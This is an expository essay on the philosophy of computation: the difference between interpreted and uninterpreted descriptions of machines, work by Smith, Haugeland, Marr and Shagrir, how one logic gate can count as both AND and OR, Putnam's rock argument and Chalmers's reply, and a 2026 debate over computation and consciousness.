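# Interpreted and uninterpreted descriptions of what a computer does

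## Two ways to describe what a computer does

People describe what a computer does in two ways. An interpreted description is based on what the machine's states and outputs stand for. For example, the machine adds two numbers, finds the shortest route to an airport, or forecasts rain. An uninterpreted description leaves out what the states stand for and covers only how the machine's physical or formal states cause one another. For example, when two particular wires both carry a high voltage, a third wire goes low. Both descriptions can be true of the same machine at the same time, but different evidence supports each, and people can call an answer wrong only when they use an interpreted description.

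In the philosophy of computing, the distinction bears on what a computer is. It also matters in practice, because nearly every claim about what software or an AI system can do is an interpreted description, and someone has to justify the step from the machine's states to the things they supposedly stand for.

### Meaning and mechanism

In *Computational Reflections*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) argues that computing is an interplay of meaning and mechanism. Meaning includes everything by which one thing is about another, such as reference, representation, symbols and models. Mechanism includes concrete physical configurations and what they can do to one another, such as whether a device can respond to an input or trigger an action. Smith worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and later became a professor of philosophy and information at the University of Toronto. He sets out the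 distinction in the first chapter of the book's draft, which has a foreword from November 2024. MIT Press published the book on May 12, 2026, according to the bookseller The Book Company.

Ordinary talk about computers mixes meaning with mechanism. A digital machine contains many small devices, each in one of two states, which engineers label 0 and 1. No arrangement of these devices is a number. There is only one number thirteen, and nothing can push or heat it, but many arrangements can stand for it, and each is in a particular chip and has effects there. A mark or state that stands for a number is a numeral, so Smith would call computers numeral crunchers rather than number crunchers. Anyone who takes a program's output to show that a route is the shortest, or that a number is prime, has interpreted the output.

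Even descriptions that sound purely technical, such as those that use the word "instruction", are interpreted. Suppose a machine's memory has one part for the program and another for the data. Changing the contents of either part will generally change the machine's behaviour. Programmers describe a change to the data as running the same program on different data, and a change to the program as running a different program on the same data. Smith points out that nothing in the bit patterns marks this difference.

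Interpretation also determines what counts as a wrong answer. In an example of Smith's, a program meant to list prime numbers prints 38. The characters 3 and 8 alone don't show that this is an error. In base ten they stand for thirty-eight, which is twice nineteen, but in base eleven they stand for forty-one (three elevens and eight), which is prime. Whether the output is wrong depends on the encoding, the convention by which patterns stand for items of the subject matter, and then on whether the number is prime. Smith calls this dependence deference, meaning that the standard for judging the machine's states lies in the things those states stand for. The dependence holds even when anybody can check the machine's final state with a ruler, as with a machine that arranges rows of strokes from shortest to longest. That state is still a failure if the machine's owner wanted the longest first.

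In this report, "interpretation" means what it does in logic, a mapping from a machine's states to the things they stand for. Programmers use the word in a different sense when they call Python an "interpreted language", which describes how Python programs are run rather than what they are about.

### Computing a function under an interpretation

A short formula makes the idea exact. Let M be the machine without any interpretation, considered only as a rule that leads from input patterns to output patterns. Let I be the interpretation, which assigns an item of the subject matter to each pattern. Let f be a function on the subject matter, such as addition. Then M computes f under I when, for every input pattern x in the range that matters,

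I(M(x)) = f(I(x)).

The equation compares two ways of getting from an input pattern to an item of the subject matter. On the left side, the machine runs on the pattern and we interpret its output. On the right side, we interpret the input first and apply the function to the things it stands for, without using the machine. If both sides always give the same item, the machine's causal steps correspond to the facts about the subject matter.

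A circuit for adding three-bit numbers has two sets of three input wires and one set of three output wires. When the inputs are 011 and 010, the output is 101. This is an uninterpreted fact, which an engineer could establish with a voltmeter. If we read each pattern as an ordinary binary numeral, with the digits worth four, two and one from left to right, the inputs stand for 3 and 2, and the output stands for their sum, 5. If we instead read the patterns from right to left, 011 stands for 6, while 010 and 101 still stand for 2 and 5. Under this reading the same circuit is not an adder, because 6 + 2 is not 5.

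The words "for every input pattern" matter because a single pattern can fit more than one reading. Given the inputs 001 and 010, the circuit outputs 011, which is 1 + 2 = 3 read from left to right and 4 + 2 = 6 read from right to left, both correct sums. The reversed reading is correct whenever no column produces a carry, as happens for 27 of the 64 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester who tried only those pairs would have no reason to prefer either reading.

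Under the usual reading, the circuit computes addition modulo eight, in which the count returns to zero after seven. Three output wires cannot represent a sum above seven, so 111 with 001 gives 000. The result matches ordinary addition for the 36 pairs whose sum is seven or less. Somebody who says only that the circuit adds has chosen an I and an f, but the claim is false for the other 28 pairs.

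The formula leaves open how freely I may be chosen, and if any choice were allowed, the interpretation could solve the problem instead of the machine. The halting problem, for example, is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and provably no machine can do this for every program. Yet Smith remarks that the problem becomes trivial if there are no constraints on the representation relation. An encoding might give every program that stops a name beginning with 1 and every other program a name beginning with 0, so that a machine would only have to copy the first digit. But nobody could translate a program into this code without already knowing whether it stops. So the claim that a machine computes something is useful only if people can fix the interpretation beforehand and apply it without solving the problem themselves.

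### Effective and non-effective relations

Smith uses the word "effective", which he takes from the theory of computability, for whatever belongs to mechanism. A property or relation is effective if it can make a causal difference to the machine here and now. The voltage on a wire is effective, but the fact that it stands for the number three is not, because a circuit with the same voltages and no interpretation would go through the same steps.

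Smith gives the example of a computer that is simulating traffic problems in Bangalore, modelling the decay of protons or calculating the first million digits of π. It would still be doing those things if it were shut in a lead vault or run on Alpha Centauri. Nothing has to travel between a symbol and what it stands for, so lead walls cannot block that relation the way they can block a radio signal, which is a physical influence that has to cross the space between sender and receiver.

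Computers are useful in large part because a program can deal with things that cannot act on a circuit, such as next week, a bridge that nobody has built, or prime numbers. The drawback is that the subject matter has no effect on the machine as it runs, even when the program is wrong about it. If a road in Bangalore closes, the sealed simulation of the city carries on as before, so it still represents Bangalore but is now inaccurate.

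Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that meaning depends at least partly on causal dealings with the world, such as bodily action or the practical use of words. The vault example does not refute them, because a program sealed up today still has a causal past in which people gathered figures about Bangalore's roads and chose symbols for them. The example shows only that a symbol needs no causal contact with its subject matter while the program runs. Smith is willing to grant that material activity contributes to meaning, but he claims that local causes can never make up the whole of it, because truth and reference extend to things beyond the machine. He bases this stronger claim more on the general character of thought and language than on the vault.

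If what symbols stand for has no effect on a machine, we still have to explain why machines so reliably produce outputs that fit those meanings.

### Formal systems under an interpretation

*Semantic engines*, by the philosopher John Haugeland (1981), begins its explanation with the formal system, a game with tokens, a starting position and a set of permitted moves. His first example is peg solitaire, in which the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg that was jumped. Nothing outside the game is relevant to play, it is always definite whether a peg is in a hole, and a player can check in finitely many steps whether a move is legal. The material doesn't matter either, so the game could be played with marbles or, on a big enough board, with helicopters. Haugeland also describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that looks nothing like peg solitaire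 but matches it position for position and move for move.

On Haugeland's account, a computer is an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves of a formal system by itself. Its rules depend only on the types and positions of its tokens, and in that sense they do not involve meaning.

The tokens may nonetheless have an interpretation, which Haugeland defines as a regular, systematic specification of what all of them mean. They then lead "two lives", as markers in a game and as statements about the world, and the skill lies in making the two agree. For example, a rule of school algebra allows a term that is added on both sides of an equation to be removed from both, so x + 4 = 9 + 4 becomes x = 9. A device can apply this rule by comparing marks. The rule is also truth-preserving, because whatever number x stands for, if the first equation is true, so is the second. If the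 starting tokens are true under the interpretation and every rule applied is truth-preserving, all the resulting tokens will be true as well. Haugeland writes that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax is the formal side of the system and semantics is its meaning.

This removes most of the oddity. Numbers never act on a calculator, but the people who chose its rules knew about numbers, and they picked rules that would keep the outputs true even when applied without regard to what the symbols mean. Smith similarly describes programming as a search among physically buildable mechanisms for one that meets a goal stated in terms of meaning.

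Haugeland also shows how hard it is to find an interpretation that works. Imagine a machine that prints strings from fifteen tokens, the ten digits and the signs +, −, ×, ÷ and =. One of its outputs is

84−1×5=

which is gibberish on the ordinary reading. But the tokens are only marks, and they might be in code. On one recoding the string reads 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9, which at least has the form of an equation, though a false one. On another it reads 8 − 4 = 3 + 1. There are over a trillion ways to shuffle the ordinary meanings among the fifteen tokens, and nearly all of them yield nonsense or falsehood, while the last recoding makes every one of the machine's sample outputs true. It also allows prediction. Suppose that the machine has printed 7401 and is about to print one more token. From the shapes alone nobody could guess what comes next. Under the successful recoding the string reads "9 − 6 =",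 and the next token will be the one that stands for three, which is ×.

A similar puzzle in the Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, a course text, has fourteen letters for tokens and over 87 billion possible mappings. It brings out two ways for a reading to fail. Under one mapping the strings are not even arithmetical expressions. Under another the start state is a proper sum, 0 + 0, but the machine's continuation gives the result as 24. Only under the right mapping do the same letters say that 7 + 7 is 14. The abstract of *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* draws the general moral that not everything is a computer, because not everything will bear a systematic interpretation. (Some devices will bear more than one.)

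Truth-preservation accounts for calculators and for programs that prove theorems, but Haugeland acknowledges that it accounts for much less in other systems. Questions and commands are neither true nor false, a reply in conversation has to be relevant as well as correct, and a robot's tokens have to fit what its sensors detect. For such systems, he requires only that the outputs consistently "make sense" under the interpretation. He admits that he knows of no satisfactory philosophical account of what making sense is, so a machine that talks has no guarantee like the one available for arithmetic.

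### When engineers need the interpreted description

*Lecture Notes #17 The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984), from a course Smith taught at Xerox PARC, contains a story about an inventor who invites friends to a garage in Silicon Valley to see a new computer that calculates trajectories. He unveils a large steel object on four wheels, gets in and drives away. The friends rightly protest that it is not a computer, but the reason takes some thought to see, because a car follows rules, as a computer does. According to Smith, the two differ in the kind of explanation they call for. We can explain how the car moves by saying that burning gas presses on the pistons and that the crankshaft and transmission pass the force to the wheels, without assuming that any part of the car stands for something.

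If the car has an electronic fuel injection system, an engineer can still describe the circuit in terms of voltage levels and transistor thresholds. But engineers usually take one voltage to represent how far the throttle is open and another to represent load pressure, and they use what the voltages represent to explain why the circuit is built as it is.

A fault can show the difference between the two descriptions. Suppose the wire from the throttle sensor carries four volts, which in this design stands for a throttle almost fully open, but the throttle is actually shut. Every transistor in the control circuit works as it should, yet the engine gets far too much fuel. A technician who had only the uninterpreted description would find nothing wrong in that circuit, because the fault is a mismatch between the voltage and the throttle's actual position. If a transistor had burnt out, the technician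 would need the uninterpreted description to find it. Engineers need the interpreted description to say what the circuit is for and whether its states are correct.

*Lecture Notes #17* treats fuel injection and the thermostat as borderline cases. In these devices, the signs are so closely tied to what they represent that an engineer can switch freely between the interpreted and uninterpreted descriptions, and could give up the interpreted one without losing much. This is not true of more complex machines. For example, people identify one component of a calculator as the part that divides, and if they described that component only in terms of voltages, its arrangement would seem arbitrary.

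Smith uses "interpret" in a narrow sense, for the kind of relation that a piece of language has to the situation it is about. Someone might say that drivers interpret a steering wheel as a device for getting round corners, but that gives the wheel a purpose without making it stand for anything. If this counted as interpretation, every tool would be a computer, and it would be uninformative to say that something computes.

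The same worry leads Smith to disagree with Haugeland in the PARC notes. If any system of discrete tokens and definite moves counts as computational, then so do a game of chess and a toy crane made from a construction kit whose pieces join only at fixed angles. Smith finds this absurd. He says that a chess game computes nothing except its own future, and that its pieces mean nothing. A program that plays chess is different, because parts of it stand for positions on a board. Smith wants the definition of computing to include interpretation from the start, whereas Haugeland in 1981 defines the computer as an automatic formal system and adds interpretation afterwards.

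The gap between them is smaller than it looks. Haugeland himself says in his essay that taking care of the semantics is what makes such machines computers "and not just electronic toys". The longer phrase "interpreted automatic formal system", which the Open University's *Computers* takes from his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, makes meaning part of the definition. The remaining dispute is about individuation, or what makes a computation the one it is. For Smith, a machine computes something different when the subject matter changes, whereas on the purely formal view it performs the same computation for a different use.

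### Marr's three levels

Readers who know some cognitive science may suspect that this restates David Marr's levels of analysis. Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, held in *Vision* (1982) that a full account of any information-processing machine has three parts. The computational theory describes what the machine computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm describes the encoding and the procedure. The hardware level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, applies the scheme to a cash register. The computational theory is the theory of addition, including laws such as commutativity (the order of the items does not affect the total). The algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry if the sum exceeds nine. The hardware is wires and transistors.

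Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, described four levels rather than the three he later used, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before any hardware realises them. He held that the problem to be solved determines the nature of the computation, and that the mechanisms depend on the available hardware.

An engineer can describe the machine with or without mentioning its subject matter at every level, as the three-bit adder shows. The distinction between interpreted and uninterpreted descriptions is therefore different from the distinction between the computational theory and the hardware level.

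| Level | With the subject matter | Without the subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | The circuit gives the sum of two numbers, modulo eight | A list of 64 pairs of patterns, with the pattern that follows each pair |
| Algorithm | Add the ones, then the twos, then the fours, and carry whenever a column comes to two or more | Start at the right; look up the marks in a table; write the mark it gives, and take any extra mark to the next column |
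| Hardware | This wire holds the carry from the ones column | This wire goes high when those two wires are both high |

Marr would probably have objected to the list of 64 pairs because it records what follows what without explaining why anybody would want such a machine. He considered that explanation part of the computational theory, his top level, which therefore relies heavily on interpretation. The bottom level also involves some interpretation, despite its name, because engineers label wires by what the voltages stand for, as they do in fuel injection.

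The two schemes differ most clearly in how they describe an algorithm. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, asks whether an algorithm has the form "Do P" or "In order to accomplish goal G, do P". He recalls the first time he taught a class that used spreadsheets, which he had never used himself. His assistant told him to enter a number in one cell and a number in another, then type an equals sign in a third cell and click on the first two in a prescribed way. He carried out P correctly without knowing that G was to add two integers. When he found out, he wanted to know why nobody had told him before he began.

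Whether G belongs to the algorithm affects how we describe actual programs. Rapaport reports an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, a four-line program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. If the second number is zero, the program returns the first. Otherwise it replaces the pair with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second, and starts again. Given 115 and 20, it goes to 20 and 15, then 15 and 5, then 5 and 0, and returns 5. Suppose a second machine manipulates digits in the same way, but among people who write their numbers in base thirteen. For them the numeral 115 stands for one hundred and eighty-seven and the numeral 20 for twenty-six. The machine still returns 5, although the greatest common divisor of those two numbers is 1.

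Rescorla concludes that only the base-ten machine executes the program, because the program is about numbers. Someone who thinks a program is a set of instructions for rearranging numerals would say that both machines execute it, but that one of them is useless to its owners. We can't use Marr's levels to choose between these answers, because both are about the algorithm.

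## One circuit that is both an AND gate and an OR gate

A logic gate is a small circuit that computes a simple function of its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. These gates are defined in terms of 0 and 1, but a circuit contains voltages, so somebody has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which count as 1. The same circuit can be an AND gate under one decision and an OR gate under another. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about which function it really computes.

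### Swapping the labels

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each carrying either 0 or 5 volts. The output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 volts means 1 | If 0 volts means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
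| 5 and 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if 5 volts means 1, and OR if 0 volts means 1. Electrical engineers call these conventions positive and negative logic. Both readings fit because "the output is high exactly when both inputs are high" and "the output is low exactly when at least one input is low" describe the same facts. The first description is AND with high read as 1, and the second is OR with low read as 1. In the formula I(M(x)) = f(I(x)), the machine M stays the same while the interpretation I and the function f change together.

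Two functions are duals if swapping the labels turns each into the other. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that some functions are their own duals, so swapping the labels doesn't change them. For example, a circuit that turns high into low and low into high is an inverter under either convention.

Swapping the labels turns the three-bit adder described earlier into a circuit that adds two numbers and then adds one more. Under the original labels, it turns 011 and 010 into 101. If low voltages now mean 1, the inputs read 100 and 101, or 4 and 5, and the output reads 010, or 2. The swap replaces every number n with 7 − n, so for inputs a and b the output is now 7 − [(7 − a) + (7 − b)], or a + b − 7, which equals a + b + 1 modulo eight.

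People have made practical use of this freedom. Papayannopoulos and colleagues give the example of the slide rule, on which the user adds two lengths by sliding one scale along another. Suppose the makers mark each length of x units with the number 2ˣ. Two units and three units make five units, but the marks at those lengths are 4, 8 and 32, so the user has multiplied 4 by 8. With different marks on the same sticks, the user would have been adding. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) makes the general point that different ways of decoding a device's final state can give different computations even when everything else stays the same.

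### Regrouping the voltages

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device that is ambiguous in another way. Each of its wires can carry a low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10) voltage. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a medium output. To use the device as an ordinary binary gate, an engineer has to group medium voltages with either the low or the high ones.

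| Inputs, in either order | Output | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high and high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high and medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high and low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium and medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium and low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low and low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device is an AND gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. High means 1 and low means 0 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping labels.

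A grouping produces a gate only if inputs that count as the same always give outputs that count as the same. Both groupings in the table meet this condition. Suppose instead that high and low both counted as 0 and medium counted as 1. Two highs give a high, so 0 and 0 would give 0. But a high and a low give a medium, so 0 and 0 would also give 1, and the device would not compute a function of two digits.

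Papayannopoulos and colleagues call the choice of grouping "functional indeterminacy" and the choice of labels "interpretative indeterminacy". Regrouping changes which physical states count as the same, while relabelling changes only what each group stands for. Shagrir's device allows both, so it has four readings. An engineer can group medium with low or with high, and in either case can call the resulting gate AND or OR, depending on which group means 1.

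In this circuit, regrouping has the same result as swapping the labels, because AND and OR are duals. The results differ for another of Shagrir's devices, which gives a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both inputs are low, and a medium output otherwise. This device is an OR gate if medium counts as 1 and an XOR gate if medium counts as 0. An XOR ("exclusive or") gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Swapping the labels cannot turn XOR into OR, because XOR gives each output for two of the four input combinations, while OR gives one output for three of them.

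An engineer can describe the ordinary gate with one table of voltages, and the ambiguity appears only when people say what the voltages mean. The three-range device has at least three accurate tables that leave out meaning. One has nine rows and keeps low, medium and high separate. Two others have four rows each, one merging medium with low and the other merging it with high. So anyone who describes a machine without saying what its states stand for may still have to choose which differences between those states to record.

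Shagrir gives an example in which this choice changes even what state we say the gate is in. A third device outputs high when both inputs are high, low when either input is low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate whether medium is grouped with low or with high. But when both inputs are medium, it turns 0 and 0 into 0 if medium counts as 0, and 1 and 1 into 1 if medium counts as 1.

Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir joins the AND/OR device to the XOR/OR device and feeds both the same two inputs. If medium counts as 0, the machine adds two binary digits. The XOR gate gives the ones digit and the AND gate gives the carry, so 1 and 1 give 10. If medium counts as 1, the machine is a pair of OR gates, and 1 and 1 give 11. An engineer could use such parts to build a circuit of any size that carries out two different designs at once, each with the same number of gates. Shagrir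 reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the chance of both designs computing the same overall function is close to zero once the function involves five or more such gates.

Shagrir argues that three-range parts are physically possible. He doesn't claim that ordinary chips are like this, and he grants that such parts might be costly and work badly.

### Putnam's and Searle's stronger claims

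Other philosophers have argued that the freedom to choose a description is far greater. Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s that mental states are computational states, but he turned against this idea in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), which Bishop and Nasuto discuss. He argued that any ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

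A rock can illustrate the argument. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, going A, B, A, B over four minutes, while a rock lies in the sun. Light, air and gravity keep acting on the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same physical condition and is in a different one each minute. We can define A as being in the rock's condition from minute one or minute three, and B as being in its condition from minute two or minute four. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B. The method works for any sequence of states and any object that keeps changing.

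If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the object must have them too, but the method still supplies whatever inner states the description requires. Saying that something has a certain computational organisation would then only mean that it behaves as if it did. Putnam concluded that functionalism, which he had once defended, would imply behaviourism, the view that there is nothing more to a mind than its behaviour. Bishop argues that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, and a rock runs every program, then rocks would be conscious. He takes this as a reason to reject the idea that programs can produce consciousness.

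The rock is an extreme case of regrouping, just as the encoding for the halting problem was an extreme case of relabelling. The rock example groups conditions that have nothing in common except that they occurred in the same minute. Researchers have since proved a similar result about algorithms in neural networks.

John Searle made a related claim in 1992 on different grounds. On Haugeland's account, a machine's tokens have types before anyone gives them a meaning. Searle denied that physics contains even this much. He argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because the same physical states can bear incompatible syntactic readings. A wire's voltage is there whether or not anyone describes it, but on his view nothing is a 0, a symbol or a token until somebody treats it as one. If Searle is right, an engineer who describes a circuit in terms of bits has already added something to it,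 even if the bits stand for nothing. (His better-known Chinese room argument is about something else, whether following formal rules is enough for understanding.)

Alexander Lerchner (2026) makes this point with a musical example, which Ma and Kanai (2026) recount in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. A voltage that rises and falls over time can be read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same piece backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices. Nothing in the voltage favours one reading over the others. Lerchner calls the agent who chooses among them the "mapmaker", and he concludes that computation presupposes a conscious mind and so cannot produce one.

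### Chalmers's reply

Few philosophers accept that a rock computes everything, but explaining what is wrong with the argument takes some care. The usual response is to restrict which mappings count, rather than reject them all, because any account needs some way to get from a physical device to an abstract machine. For example, *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2026) defines a system's computation by maps between its evolution and that of an abstract machine.

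David Chalmers proposed such a restriction in the 1990s. An automaton's rule specifies what it would do from every state and with every input, including those that never occur. So a physical system implements the automaton only if it would have made the right transitions in those cases too. The mapping for the rock covers only the four minutes that actually passed. If a cloud had blocked the sun in minute two, the rock would have entered a condition that the mapping doesn't mention, and nothing ensures that it would have counted as an A or a B.

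The unused cases distinguish a gate from a dead piece of wire. Suppose both inputs of the 5-volt gate stay at 0 volts for one minute. The output also stays at 0 volts, and a dead wire in place of the gate would have given the same reading. But the gate's output would have risen if both inputs had risen, and an engineer can check this by raising them. Ma and Kanai make a similar point about a recording of a working circuit. The recording passes through all the right values in the right order, but changing one of them halfway through doesn't have the effects it would have had in the original circuit.

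Chalmers's condition rules out the rock but allows both readings of the 5-volt gate. Every row of the voltage table holds even if no one ever tries it, and swapping the labels doesn't change the table. Shagrir's three-range device also meets the condition, because both of its four-row tables would hold for any inputs. Some philosophers have suggested further restrictions, such as requiring that the states a mapping groups together be physically similar or in the same place. These would still allow medium voltages to be grouped with either low or high ones, because medium voltages are next to both and all three occur in the same wires.

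The ambiguity is therefore limited. Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation, and he doesn't find this alarming. A theory on which one gate computes two related functions can still explain why a calculator gives the right answers and a rock doesn't, whereas a theory on which everything computes everything could not. Even Bishop and Nasuto, who are much less sympathetic to computational theories of mind, note that people can consistently assign fewer functions to a system as it grows more complex. Haugeland's fifteen-token puzzle is an example. Shagrir's large double circuits are compatible with this, because they are ambiguous only by careful design.

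### What settles which function it computes

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) define their subject as cases in which a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it is actually computing. Chalmers can say that the three-range device computes both AND and OR, without choosing between them. Other philosophers think that there is normally one right answer in a given use, but they disagree about what makes it right, which is a dispute about how computations are individuated.

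Shagrir's answer is semantic, meaning that it depends on what the machine's states stand for. Suppose two people each have a machine that adds binary digits. One is the double machine described above, and the other is an ordinary adder with no second reading. As long as both people are adding, we would say the machines perform the same computation, even though the double machine could also serve as a pair of OR gates. Later the owner of the double machine uses it for a job that needs two OR gates. The machines now perform different computations, although nothing inside either has changed.

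Shagrir infers from this that something other than a machine's inner workings must select the computation. One might object that other properties need no such selection. A piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature without a further fact that picks out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir replies that the two machines also share a design, the adder, but this isn't enough to make them compute the same thing when their jobs differ. He argues that content is at least part of the missing factor. The three-range device computes AND if low and medium voltages both stand for zero and high ones stand for one, but it computes OR if only low voltages stand for zero.

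On this view, the device always *implements* both gates, which involves no meaning, but it usually *computes* only one of them. Mark Sprevak (2010) also holds that content determines which gate the device computes, but he does not separate implementation from computation in this way. The semantic view also easily accounts for the 5-volt gate, which computes AND for people who use 5 volts to stand for "true".

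A semantic view also limits what counts as a computer. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) observes that nearly every mechanism with distinct states implements some automaton, including light switches and deadbolt locks, but that we don't call these computers because they don't manipulate representations. Not every change to a representation is a computation, either. Someone who rubs out the top half of each digit in a chalked "86" is left with something like "00", but has not computed anything. In an electronic machine, the voltages are the representations, so a computation has to change the voltages, and warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not a computation. By this standard, a gate in a drawer does not compute if nobody is using its voltages to represent anything.

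Gualtiero Piccinini (2015) rejects the idea that computation needs content. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to a rule that could also apply in another material. Its function is what it is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. The labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but how the mechanism handles its voltages determines which voltages count as the same state.

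Some mechanists look only inside the device to decide what it computes. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo both argue that the difference between AND and OR is not computational. Dewhurst grants that a gate has no definite logical status until someone settles what its states represent, but says the computation is the same either way. This seems natural for the 5-volt gate, since anyone who builds it, repairs it or replaces it with a copy can ignore the labels.

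The three-range device causes them more trouble. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo take the most detailed table, which has nine rows, to give the device's computation. This produces a single answer without mentioning meaning or use. But it also means that a three-range device and an ordinary two-voltage gate perform different computations even when both work as AND gates in identical adders. Shagrir's example of the two adding machines makes that conclusion hard to accept.

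Piccinini, like Nir Fresco and Marcin Miłkowski, looks beyond the device to how it interacts with its surroundings. Suppose an engineer connects the output of the three-range device to a switch that turns on a lamp at 7 volts or more. Low and medium outputs now have the same effect, because neither lights the lamp. If the preceding device in the circuit sends out only low and high voltages, the lamp lights only when both inputs are high, as with an AND gate. If the engineer replaces the switch with one that responds at 4 volts, a medium output also lights the lamp, and the device works as an OR gate. The wiring therefore determines how the voltages are grouped, without anyone having to say what they stand for.

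This weakens the last step of Shagrir's argument. His example of the two machines shows that what the device computes depends on something outside it, but that could be the wiring. He has to show that the wiring alone can't determine what the device computes, or that it does so only because it fixes what the voltages represent.

The 5-volt gate's physical connections apparently can't settle whether it computes AND or OR. If its output is connected to a lamp that lights at 5 volts, the lamp is on when both inputs are high and off when at least one input is low. These are two descriptions of the same arrangement, so the lamp doesn't show which function the gate computes. If the lamp were a warning light, one might say that its purpose is to light up, so "on" should count as 1. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Piccinini, Fresco and Miłkowski think such functional clues can settle the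 labels as well as the grouping. But then the answer depends on the lamp's purpose, since its physical connections fit both readings equally well. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo would say that there was nothing to settle.

Frances Egan treats the content of a computational state as a gloss, a commentary that helps people see how a computational theory explains something but isn't part of the theory. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she discusses a system that connects two sensors to a mechanical arm. In one situation Shagrir describes, the arm moves when one or both sensors are stimulated and otherwise stays still. Shagrir argues that such a system could compute more than one function and that, in at least some cases, we can tell which one only from the content. If so, Egan's computational description would itself be partly a gloss. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir agrees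 with her that computational theories mention only physical states and mathematical functions, but he claims that what the states represent in the world still determines which mathematical function the system computes.

The views agree about what an engineer could measure but differ on whether two devices are doing the same thing. As with the fuel injection circuit, which answer to choose usually depends on why someone is asking.

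### The 2026 dispute over causal organisation

The choice has larger consequences for those who think that consciousness depends on computation. Whether something is conscious can hardly depend on how an onlooker labels its voltages, so if computation always depends on labels, consciousness can't depend on computation. Ma and Kanai accept the first part of this reasoning but reject the conclusion, holding that labels are relative to an observer but causal organisation is not. Calling a certain voltage in a transistor "1" is a convention, and engineers choose the threshold at which it counts as high. Once they have chosen, the device determines whether that voltage opens the next gate, whatever the voltage is called.

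Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that any computational property must meet if consciousness is to depend on it. The property must stay the same when we rename the system's states without changing how they affect one another. It must also show up when someone intervenes on the system, so that changing one part alters what the others do next. These are only minimum conditions, and Ma and Kanai say that meeting them would not make a system conscious.

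Calling the 5-volt gate an AND gate does not meet the conditions, because renaming the voltages makes it an OR gate. We can also say that the gate's output matches its inputs when they agree and is always the same voltage when they differ. This description meets the conditions, because it holds whatever anyone calls the two voltages, and anyone can test it by changing an input.

Grouping is a harder problem for Ma and Kanai. They admit that scientists have to choose how to divide a system into states, but they argue that this differs from choosing labels because a division can turn out to be wrong. They are right about the grouping that put high and low together, which failed when we compared two rows of the table. But the AND grouping and the OR grouping both predict correctly whatever an experimenter does to the inputs, so no experiment could rule out either.

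Ma and Kanai suggest that a measure based on the system's own behaviour can select the right level of detail. One candidate is effective information, which is higher when a system's responses tell us more about what someone did to it. Suppose an experimenter tries every combination of inputs equally often. If the device involves no chance, its effective information in bits is

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of combinations that lead to each output. With all three voltages kept apart, one combination in nine gives a high output, one gives a low output and seven give a medium one, which comes to about 0.99 bits. Under either grouping into two digits, one combination in four gives one output and three give the other, which comes to about 0.81 bits.

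The measure therefore favours the nine-row table, as Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo do, and gives AND and OR the same score. Any other measure that ignores the names of the voltages must also score them equally, because exchanging "high" and "low" throughout the nine-row table leaves the table unchanged but turns the AND grouping into the OR grouping. So Ma and Kanai can say that the device has an organisation of its own, but they would have to add that being an AND gate is not part of that organisation.

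Bishop and Nasuto deny that causal organisation makes computation any less dependent on an observer. Part of their argument concerns mechanistic accounts, such as David Kaplan and Carl Craver's proposal that a good computational model of the brain must map onto the parts of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto accept this standard for models, but they argue that meeting it shows only that a model is an apt description. Someone still had to choose the system's boundary, its states, and what counts as input and output, and a close fit does not turn those choices into facts about the mechanism.

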